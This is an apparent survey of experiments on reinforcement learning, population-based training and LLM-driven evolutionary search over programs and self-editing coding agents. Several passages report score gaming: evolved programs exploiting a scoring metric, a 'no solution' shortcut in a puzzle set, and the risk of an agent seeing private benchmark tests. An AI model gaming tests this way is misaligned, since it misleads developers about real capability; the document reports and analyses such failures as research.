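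In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that needed a search tool. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on expert solutions to the same questions. All models had 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds per attempt.

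| 100 test questions of each kind | Base model solves | After GRPO | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. The trained model's lead on dependent searches grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics. But the lead was only four questions out of 100, and the mathematics questions, which were unrelated to the training, show that a model can gain and lose three questions without any change in ability. Across the two kinds of search question, ten of the twelve changes were gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least that many gains would occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real but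 small.

On dependent searches, the model fine-tuned on expert examples solved 73 questions, four fewer than the base model. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. The model seems to have learned more from its own attempts than from expert examples, at least with so few examples. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better use of the search results rather than better searches.

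### "Impossible" needs a number of attempts

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capabilities as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition makes expanding a model's capabilities impossible, because unrestricted sampling gives every answer a nonzero probability. In practice, researchers count a problem as unsolvable after a certain number of failed attempts, which varies between studies. If a model fails all 64 attempts, its success rate is below about 4.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The limit falls to 1.2% for 256 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. An increase in success rate from 1% to 20% could therefore count as a new ability in Zhai and colleagues' study but as greater reliability in Yue and colleagues' AIME tests.

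Which problems a model can solve also depends on how it samples tokens. In the tests by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the model chose each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens that made up at least 95% of the probability. Under this rule, the model always chooses a token that has a probability of 96%, so it cannot produce an answer that requires a different token at that step. If training lowers that probability to 90%, the next most likely token becomes available. The trained model could then solve a problem that the base model would fail in any number of attempts, although the base model might have solved it under a looser rule.

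*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) tests more strictly whether training expands what a model can solve, using school-level competition problems that common open models with up to 8 billion weights fail even with 1,024 attempts. If a model trained from one of these starts to solve them, it has probably learned to do something the base model could not do in that many attempts. Two small models trained by reinforcement learning, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, did poorly on these problems even when given 1,024 attempts at each.

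The Nemotron model is significant because it came out of ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning that Cai and colleagues cite as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model solves. ProRL's gains may be real but limited to other kinds of task. Longer training is not enough by itself, since pass@256 fell as training continued in experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the conflicting results, which is that many earlier experiments covered a single subject and stopped before the models had explored enough.

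The kind of problem probably matters as well. When a task has many correct solutions that the base model already finds occasionally, RLVR can add little at high k (many attempts per problem) and can reduce the variety of solutions. RLVR has more room to extend what the model can solve on tasks that require long chains of steps, because the base model is very unlikely to complete the whole chain even when it can do each step.

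All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and most used models with 7 or 8 billion. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR has kept most studies to this range. The training sets were small too, from 200 search questions to about 17,000 mathematics problems. Developers of the largest models can train for much longer, on more varied tasks and with more tools, so they may see larger gains and avoid the losses more easily. Each experiment also trained one model at a time, so the results don't show whether several learners trained together would preserve more variety.

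## Experiments with populations of reinforcement learners

A developer who trains eight learners at once can keep the best one at the end, or let weak learners copy strong ones during training, which is called *population-based training*. The method usually also changes the training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), so learners pass on both weights and settings.

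Measuring what selection adds to training requires comparing the population with the same number of learners trained separately, and ideally with the best of them.

### The original method

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which each learner trains by gradient descent with its own settings. At intervals, a learner in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random learner in the top 20%, multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training.

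The comparison runs used the same number of learners, with random settings and no copying. On 15 levels of a 3D game environment, the best learner averaged 93% of human performance without copying and 106% with it. The best learner's score rose from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on StarCraft II mini-games.

Copying weights and changing settings seem to work best together. In a comparison on four of the 3D levels, the full method beat random settings on all four. Copying only weights won on two and lost on two, and copying and changing only settings won on one and lost on three.

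Jaderberg and colleagues traced the family trees of two populations and found that all the final learners in each descended from a single initial one. Barton and Sachdeva's theory predicts the same for any population without recombination. But these learners kept training, so the surviving line could go far beyond its founder.

Choosing by current score can also favor short-term gains over the final result. For example, a lower learning rate often gives a quick gain but slows later progress. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that the final result can be worse than with a good hand-tuned schedule. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes two kinds of collapse from selecting too often, one where the population loses its diversity and one where it loses its useful range of settings.

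An early variant in *IMPALA* (2018) allowed no copying during the first 20 million frames of play. It also changed settings in learners that had copied nothing, which increased diversity. It replaced the factor 0.8 with 1/1.2, because a setting multiplied by 1.2 and then by 0.8 ends 4% below where it started.

### Why copying along the way can beat choosing at the end

Suppose training has ten stages, and each adds 2 points to a learner's true score on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point due to luck. After ten stages, eight independent learners will have gained 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, and the best of them should have gained about 24.5. If all eight instead copy the best learner after every stage, each stage adds about 3.4 points, for a total gain of about 34.

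Copies of a model inherit its luck in training, which is stored in the weights, but not its luck in testing. Repeated copying can therefore combine many lucky stages of training that no single run would have had. The invented example assumes that tests are perfect and that leads last. Copying helps much less if every run approaches the same maximum score or if early leaders tend to fall back.

### Population-Based Post-Training

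Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to RLVR. Their method, PBPT, usually trains eight LoRA adapters of one base model. All eight start with the same weights, but in the main experiments the algorithm randomly alters the settings of five before training begins. It then repeats these steps:

1. Each learner trains with its own settings and regularly takes a validation test. The algorithm stores its score, weights and settings.
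2. After each test, the algorithm compares the learner with the others at equal compute. For each of the others, it uses the latest score from when that learner had run for no longer than this one.
3. If the learner is not among the bottom two, it continues unchanged. If it is, the next step depends on how far it trails the best learner.
4. If the gap is large, the learner takes over a stronger learner's weights. For each setting, it keeps its own value or takes the other learner's, with equal probability (*crossover*). The algorithm then mutates the settings.
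5. If the gap is moderate, the learner keeps its weights and the algorithm only mutates its settings. If the gap is small, nothing changes.

A gap is large if it exceeds both the standard deviation of the scores and 5% of the best score. It is moderate if it exceeds both a tenth of the standard deviation and 2% of the best score. For example, if the best learner scores 80% and the standard deviation is 3 points, a bottom-two learner at 75% gets new weights, one at 78% gets only new settings, and one at 79% carries on as before.

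In most experiments, each setting has a 20% chance of mutating. A mutation multiplies or divides a numerical setting by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5, or flips an on/off setting. It can also switch a learner between two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Equal compute matters because some settings make each training step much slower. If the algorithm compared the learners' latest scores, a learner could win because it had used more computing time. The thresholds make it less likely that a good learner loses its weights after an unlucky test. After any change, the learner also runs for at least 40 more minutes before the algorithm can change it again.

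Crossover in PBPT mixes settings but not weights, so it can't combine two learners' skills as merging can.

### The Enigmata experiment

The most informative comparison uses Enigmata, a collection of puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper. Xu and colleagues first corrected many faults in the collection. Before that, a model that always answered "no solution" in one family of sliding puzzles would have earned about half the marks, and selection could have spread that behavior.

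Eight learners were trained from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, for 66 hours each on four GPUs. One set of runs started from carefully tuned settings, and another from plausible but poor ones, including a learning rate twice as high. The table gives accuracy on 998 test puzzles, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "chosen" learner is the one with the highest average validation score.

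| Method | Tuned start: mean of eight | Tuned start: chosen learner | Poor start: mean of eight | Poor start: chosen learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 75.40% | 78.00% | 40.87% | 45.86% |
| Selection alone | 77.73% | 77.76% | 70.07% | 70.47% |
| Selection and mutation | 77.59% | 78.12% | 76.40% | 76.74% |

Starting from tuned settings, selection alone raised the mean score by 2.3 points, and mutation added nothing further. Selection mainly replaced the weaker learners with relatives of the stronger ones. But a developer usually wants one good model, and the gain over the best independent run is much less clear than the gain in the mean. Training eight independent learners and choosing one by its validation score would have produced a model that scored 78.00%. The full method produced one that scored 78.12%, a difference of about one puzzle in 998.

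Selection helped failing runs recover when the learners started with poor settings. The independent learners improved at first, then got much worse and never recovered. With selection alone, all eight learners kept the same poor settings but averaged 70.07%, presumably because learners that were doing badly could restart from better weights.

Part of this rescue may not require a population. The algorithm can also copy up to ten older saved versions if they scored at least as well as the current best, so it can return to weights from before a decline. A developer with a single learner could do the same from backups, but Xu and colleagues don't report testing this. The 40.87% is also an average from late in training, and anyone watching the validation scores would have kept an earlier, better checkpoint.

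With poor starting settings, mutation added another 6.3 points to the mean, bringing it within about a point of the result with tuned settings. By the end, the median learning rate had fallen from 0.0001 to 0.000027, and the median number of answers per training problem had risen from 4 to 10, which makes each update less noisy. This experiment allowed larger and more frequent mutations, with factors of up to 2.5. Mutating settings seems to help most when the shared starting point is bad, since there is more to correct.

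Every learner kept training by gradient descent between tests, so copies soon became different from each other again. The experiment therefore does not test selection without new variation, despite the term "selection alone".

Xu and colleagues also ran the tuned version with 16 learners. The highest test score any learner reached at any time was 80.96%, compared with 79.36% in the population of eight. Luck inflates both figures, because each is the best of many tests. The larger population also used twice as much compute, and they did not compare it with 16 independent learners, so it is hard to say how much the extra copying and mutation helped.

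### Results on other benchmarks

The gains were larger on two other benchmarks, Nemotron and AppWorld. Nemotron mixes mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as email and shopping. AppWorld has a normal test and a harder "challenge" test. The table shows results for the 4-billion-weight model, again with tuned settings.

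| Method | Nemotron: mean | Nemotron: chosen | AppWorld normal: mean | AppWorld normal: chosen | AppWorld challenge: mean | AppWorld challenge: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same settings | 49.28 | 56.81 | 76.99 | 78.47 | 56.83 | 68.35 |
| Independent, varied starting settings | 45.89 | 60.01 | 75.61 | 72.77 | 52.69 | 51.14 |
| Mutation during training, no copying | 52.19 | 57.00 | 77.77 | 81.55 | 56.53 | 54.00 |
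| Full PBPT | 60.57 | 62.03 | 84.73 | 86.90 | 63.18 | 64.24 |
| Full PBPT, fixed answer settings | 58.60 | 59.41 | 82.77 | 84.05 | 60.33 | 62.64 |

PBPT had the highest mean on every test. Its chosen learner beat the chosen independent learner by 5.2 points on Nemotron and 8.4 on AppWorld's normal test, but scored 4.1 points lower on AppWorld's challenge test. AppWorld's validation set has only 55 tasks, so choosing a learner by its validation score is unreliable there. In the PBPT population, the learner with the lowest validation score got 67.15% on the challenge test, which was higher than the result for the learner with the highest validation score.

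With a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen learner scored 64.1% on Nemotron with PBPT and 59.4% without it. PBPT also had a higher mean on Gaia2, which tests agents on personal-assistant tasks.

A second PBPT run on Nemotron, with a different random seed, averaged 59.76%, compared with 60.57% in the original run. The second run is useful evidence because the eight learners within a run copy each other, so their results are not independent. The difference between the two runs is far smaller than the gain in the mean.

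However, the gain over the best independent learner on Nemotron depends on the comparison. Training eight learners separately with varied starting settings and choosing one by validation would have produced a model that scored 60.01%, while the chosen learner in the second PBPT run scored 60.06%. So on Nemotron, most of the advantage for a single model may have come from trying varied settings and choosing well at the end. On AppWorld, the same approach did badly, and PBPT beat it by 14 points on the normal test.

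The algorithm could also change a learner's sampling temperature during tests and, on AppWorld, how much the learner could write in each turn. Such changes can raise a score without improving the weights. With these settings fixed, mean scores were 2 to 3 points lower but still well above those of independent learners.

### What copying adds to better settings

Xu and colleagues tested mutation without copying by letting the algorithm alter the settings of weak learners but never transfer weights or settings between learners. This raised the Nemotron mean by 2.9 points, compared with 11.3 for full PBPT, and the score on AppWorld's normal test by 0.8 points, compared with 7.7, so most of the gain required copying.

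They also tested whether PBPT had simply found better settings. They combined the settings of the final Nemotron population into one fixed set, mostly by taking medians, and used it to train eight new learners from the base model. These learners did better than the original independent learners but worse than the PBPT population.

This result could have several explanations. Copied weights may have given the population an advantage that settings alone could not supply. Or the best settings may change during training, so settings from the end would not suit the beginning. In the Enigmata run that started from tuned settings, the learning rate rose early and fell later, and learners tended to use more answers per problem towards the end. The median of eight learners' settings may also be a combination that no successful learner used. A better test would train new learners with the full sequence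 of settings that led to the best model.

None of these experiments measures pass@k or counts newly solved problems, so the higher accuracy may only reflect greater reliability.

### PopuLoRA: learners that set each other's tasks

In PBPT, all the learners train on the same fixed collection of tasks. In *PopuLoRA*, Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained two populations that produce tasks for each other. *Teachers* write programming puzzles, *students* try to solve them, and a program checks the answers by running the code. The teachers and students are all LoRA adapters of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

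A student earns a reward for correct answers. A teacher's reward for a valid puzzle is the share of the student's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the teacher earns 0.875. This favours puzzles that are difficult but still possible, which can also teach the student something.

The algorithm rates teachers and students by their results against each other and tends to pair those of similar strength. Every ten training steps, it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each population with offspring of the highest-rated members. Unlike PBPT, it mutates the weights themselves, for example by adding noise, and can combine the weights of two parents.

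Castanyer and colleagues compared the populations with a single learner that wrote and solved its own puzzles. The single learner drifted towards easy puzzles, and by step 100 one of them was a function that multiplied a number by three. The populations' puzzles became more complex, and the students' success rate rose and fell as the advantage shifted back and forth between teachers and students.

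The table shows average scores on ten programming and mathematics benchmarks, and separately on one of them, LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming-contest problems.

| Set-up | All ten benchmarks | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8 | 14.3 |
| One learner that sets its own tasks | 42.3 | 16.5 |
| One teacher and one student: the student | 45.4 | 17.3 |
| Four teachers and four students: mean student | 45.5 | 27.4 |
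| Eight of each, half as many training steps: mean student | 42.5 | 20.9 |

All of these set-ups beat the base model, the single model they all started from. But one teacher and one student did about as well overall as four of each, and Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles is the main cause of the improvement. A larger population clearly helped on LiveCodeBench, where the four students led the single student by 10 points. On the other nine benchmarks, the single student was about a point ahead on average.

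The comparison with the single learner is less reliable. Each adapter received as much training as that learner, so a population of eight received eight times as much in total, although it took only 1.31 times as long because the adapters share most of their computation. The paper also reports inconsistent scores for the single learner. Its MATH-500 score is 59.4% in the main text and 65.5% in the detailed table, so the population's lead is either about 10 points or about 4.

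Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge that mutation and crossover only rearrange what the adapters have already learned, and that new behaviour comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. When they crossed parents trained on different kinds of puzzle, the offspring needed about 20 more training steps to perform nearly as well as each parent on that parent's kind of puzzle. Crossover can therefore combine two skills in one model without lasting damage. They did not compare whole populations with and without the replacement step, so it is unclear whether breeding from the highest-rated members improved the final models.

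## Search in which a language model proposes changes to programs and agents

A developer can also apply selection to something a model writes, such as a program, without changing the model's weights. The model proposes a change to the program, a test scores the new version, and high-scoring programs become parents of the next ones. These searches have found mathematical constructions better than any known before, so they can clearly go beyond the programs they start with. It is less clear how much of this success comes from evolution, because asking the same model many times sometimes works about as well for the same money.

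### The programs vary and the model does not

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score programs automatically. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts the programs, their scores and any background information into a prompt.
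3. A language model proposes a change, usually by naming lines to replace and writing new ones.
4. The system applies the change, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores the new program and its score in the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up paper, describes the model as the source of variation and the scoring function as the measure of fitness. Each new program inherits text from earlier programs. In a similar search over agents, each new agent inherits *scaffolding*, which is the code, tools and prompts around the model.

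The model's weights stay the same throughout, unlike in RLVR, so a developer who deletes the database is left with the model she started with. But the model's edits are much better informed than random changes to weights, because it has learned from a great deal of human code.

### Ten edits with a 1% chance each

Suppose a much better program is ten edits away from the starting one, and the model has a 1% chance of making each edit once the earlier ones are in place. The chance of making all ten in one attempt is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the search keeps each success and continues from there, each edit takes 100 attempts on average, so all ten take about 1,000.

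The model would almost never write the final program from scratch, but it has a 1% chance of writing it when its prompt contains a program that needs only one more edit. The model is equally capable in both cases, and only the prompt differs. A search can therefore reach programs that the model would not produce in any realistic number of separate attempts from scratch.

This advantage shrinks quickly if the edits are easy:

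| Chance of each edit | Average attempts if all ten must come at once | Average attempts if the search keeps each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10²⁰ | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 20 |
| 80% | 9 | 13 |

In the last row, starting from scratch each time takes slightly fewer attempts, because one attempt can make all ten edits.

The calculation assumes that every correct edit raises the score, so the search can keep it. If two edits help only together, a search that keeps only improvements has to make both in one attempt. That takes 10,000 attempts on average instead of 200, and raises the total to 10,800. If the score doesn't rise until all ten edits are in place, the search is no better than starting from scratch on every attempt.

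Keeping some programs that don't score better can help. If the search keeps the program with the first edit of the pair and gives it a tenth of later attempts, finding the pair takes about 1,100 attempts instead of 10,000. But the search can't distinguish this program from others that won't lead to an improvement, so it has to use attempts on those too.

### What AlphaEvolve found

The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve's was the first in 56 years to need fewer for real or complex numbers and also work recursively on larger matrices.

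It did this by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent. The evolution began with a standard program of this type and reached the successful one after 15 mutations. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from the language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions.

AlphaEvolve also searched for solutions to more than 50 open mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the improvements were small, such as raising the best known *kissing number* in 11 dimensions, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, from 592 to 593. These results are gains over the founder. The record-breaking constructions also count as newly solved tasks in an unusually strong sense,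 because no person had solved them either.

To test whether evolution mattered, Novikov and colleagues ran a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. With the same compute, this version did worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, averaged over three runs. Results also got worse when the prompt left out background information and, on the matrix problem, when the system used only a small language model. The paper reports these results as curves of an aggregate score, so it is hard to tell how many multiplications evolution saved or how many spheres it added.

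### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the algorithm picks a parent agent from an archive. A separate model reads records of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the parent tries to add it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The language models' weights never change.

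| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

(Polyglot is a set of programming tasks in several languages.)

Without an archive, the agents made almost no progress because all later agents inherited each bad edit. Always editing the best agent produced about two thirds of the full method's gain on both benchmarks. Having the starting agent make all the edits produced about 60%, so letting agents modify themselves also seems to help. On Polyglot, though, these differences amount to only four or five tasks. Three runs of the full method on that benchmark averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and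 colleagues report no repeat runs for the reduced versions. None of the versions makes 80 separate edits to the starting agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well plain repeated sampling would have done.

Two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Noise may explain some of these dips, but they are what one would expect if useful edits sometimes lower the score at first.

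The headline scores probably overstate the improvement. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, which is 16.5 points rather than the headline gain of 24. Some of the improved agents also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one, so part of the gain may come from using more computation on each task.

Some of the gains transferred to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% there, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Its changes may have mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

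Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

### How often an edit helps

In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) ran a similar search on three problems in cosmology and recorded how often each model's changes worked. An "improvement" in their table is a program that scores higher than its parent, even if that parent scored well below the best program so far.

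| Proposing model | Changes proposed | Programs that ran | Improvements | Changes per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 228 | 89.5% | 32.9% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 303 | 76.2% | 29.7% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 619 | 77.9% | 28.9% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 291 | 82.1% | 28.9% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 179 | 62.6% | 25.7% | 3.9 |
| o4-mini | 320 | 65.9% | 21.9% | 4.6 |
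| GPT-5 | 186 | 84.4% | 20.4% | 4.9 |

More than a quarter of all changes were improvements, far more than one would expect from random edits to a program. The larger models averaged 3.6 changes per improvement and the smaller ones 3.8, so size made little difference. The ranking of individual models is less reliable, because not every model took part in every run and the improvement rate ranged from 13.4% on the hardest problem to 30.4% on the easiest.

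The starting program mattered a great deal in one of these problems, reconstructing the early distribution of matter in the universe from a later one. Starting from a standard algorithm, the search raised the correlation with the true distribution from 0.752 to 0.924 in 1,165 rounds. But a better human-designed algorithm already scored 0.933, and the search never rediscovered it. A second search that started from this better algorithm reached 0.959 in 386 rounds. So when the number of rounds is limited, a better starting program can help more than a longer search.

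Progress can also stop early. In another of the problems, the search raised the correlation from 0.743 to about 0.97 by round 52, and the remaining 290 rounds added less than 0.4%.

### Archives that protect variety

Populations of programs can lose their variety too. In some early runs, Li and colleagues saw every subpopulation converge on almost the same program, and further rounds then achieved little. They used two common remedies. MAP-Elites, also used in the merging experiments, here sorts programs by length, by how unusual their code is and by score, and keeps the best one of each kind. An *island model* splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. AlphaEvolve's database draws on both ideas.

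The Darwin Gödel Machine protects variety through its choice of parents. An agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its score as a fraction and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that scores 50% and has nine such offspring is about as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20% and has none. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent by its whole *clade*, meaning the agent and its descendants. This fits Harris's theory of AI systems that design their successors.

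*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some evidence that these mechanisms help. On packing 26 circles into a square, a simpler evolutionary search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. Showing the model other programs for inspiration was also important. This resembles recombination, because the model can take an idea from one program and add it to another.

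### Plain sampling at the same cost

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) made the most useful comparison with repeated sampling. It tested three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. The second, *sequential sampling*, generated a batch of programs, showed the model a random selection of those that ran, and asked for a new batch. The third was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same brief prompts.

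Plain sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on two problems, equally well on two and worse on five. Sequential sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on four, equally well on two and worse on three. The table shows five of the problems, and higher values are better in every row.

| Problem | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
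| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that no three form a small triangle) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling resembles the control line in a breeding experiment because a program's score does not affect its chance of becoming a parent, as long as the program runs. New programs can still build on old ones, and the method's good results suggest that this often matters more than carefully choosing which programs to build on.

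AlphaEvolve did much better on kissing numbers, where a good solution probably requires many steps. But its budget is unknown and probably much larger than $20, and it had more expert guidance, so evolution may not explain the better result.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, which makes the comparison less certain. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks and found that their ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40 runs. On another task, many short runs used the budget better than fewer runs of the usual length.

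Methods that make the same number of proposals can also differ in how many tokens they use, because prompts that contain earlier programs are longer. For this reason, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for giving plain sampling the same number of tokens as evolution. The difference can be large. In *Population-Evolve* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a method that evolves written answers to mathematics problems scored 7.9 points higher on the hardest benchmark than a vote over 64 separate answers. But it wrote up to 272 answers per problem, and its later prompts each contained 16 earlier solutions.

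### Programs that exploit the test

A search can also improve a program's score without making the program more useful. Li and colleagues at first scored their reconstructions by average accuracy across all distance scales. The search found programs that were slightly better at small scales and much worse at large ones, which matter most to cosmologists. A penalty for poor large-scale accuracy solved the problem. Rechecking programs after the search can also catch such errors. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, rerunning the candidate programs eliminated a fivefold headline gain and the resulting ranking of strategies.

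In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so cheating was an obvious risk. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no agents with memorised answers. The transfer to other benchmarks also suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

Luck in testing is harder to eliminate when the programs are agents, because their scores vary from run to run. Gideoni and colleagues examined scaffolds for competition mathematics that automated searches had chosen after three evaluations each. When they evaluated each scaffold ten times, the scores fell, and ShinkaEvolve was no better than plain sampling. Every search had chosen scaffolds that did worse on the test questions than a simple majority vote.

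The problem can be small when scores are less noisy. *CVEvolve* (2026) reports that a program evolved to process scientific data had an error of 0.20 during development and 0.23 on held-out data. The OpenEvolve search that produced this program had stopped improving by 500 rounds, although another system found a program with a held-out error of 0.12. A search can therefore stop improving before it finds the best possible program.

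### What the model doesn't know

The search depends on the model suggesting useful changes, so outside information can help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared searches with and without a step that looks up relevant research. On a molecular prediction task with a starting score of 0.791, the best program found without this step scored 0.797 and appeared in the first generation. With the step, the score reached 0.815 in the fifth generation.

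Advice from people has a similar effect. In Gideoni and colleagues' circle-packing experiments, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where the goal was to lower a bound, every method reduced it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. The search had not made this change because the problem's definition was fixed.

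### Training the model on its discoveries

When a search ends, its discoveries are stored in the database, but the model is no more likely to make them again. If the developer trained the model on the programs it found, its weights could absorb some of what they contain, and models built from it would inherit the change. This would be a retraining loop like the ones described earlier, except that the model would train on answers it would almost never write in one attempt. If training doubled the chance of each useful edit on a similar problem from 1% to 2%, the next ten-edit search would take 500 attempts on average instead of 1,000.

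It's unclear how well retraining the proposing model works in practice. A model trained on a few record-breaking programs might learn only those programs, and its later suggestions could become less varied. In earlier work, Surina and colleagues continually fine-tuned the proposing model by reinforcement learning during the search. Novikov and colleagues mention this work but say its benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale need more investigation. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining to future work because of its cost.

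AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models propose the program changes that AlphaEvolve tests, so the search has indirectly helped to train the kind of model it depends on. But faster training only saves time and money, and doesn't put AlphaEvolve's discovery into the new model's weights.

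## Evidence from released models and their descendants

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and publish the result, which others can fine-tune in turn. The website Hugging Face hosts about two million models, and some lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long. These families show what descendants keep and change when thousands of developers build on one another's work. They are much weaker evidence of what selection achieves, because developers don't publish most of the variants they try and discard.

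### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models. Someone who uploads a fine-tune can add a tag that names its parent, and the researchers used these tags to join models into family trees. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are compressed copies that store the weights less precisely. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

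Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by treating each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short record of details such as the model's licence, task and supported languages. They compared the terms in two models' records, giving rare terms more weight, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. They used only fine-tuning links, about 191,000 of them, and left out merges so that every model had a single parent, as in asexual reproduction.

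Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, and the resemblance faded over the generations. But siblings were more alike, on average, than parent and child, which is the opposite of what ordinary asexual inheritance with random mutation would produce. If each child changes a tenth of its parent's traits at random, it matches its parent on 90% of them but its sibling on only about 81%, because both siblings have changed.

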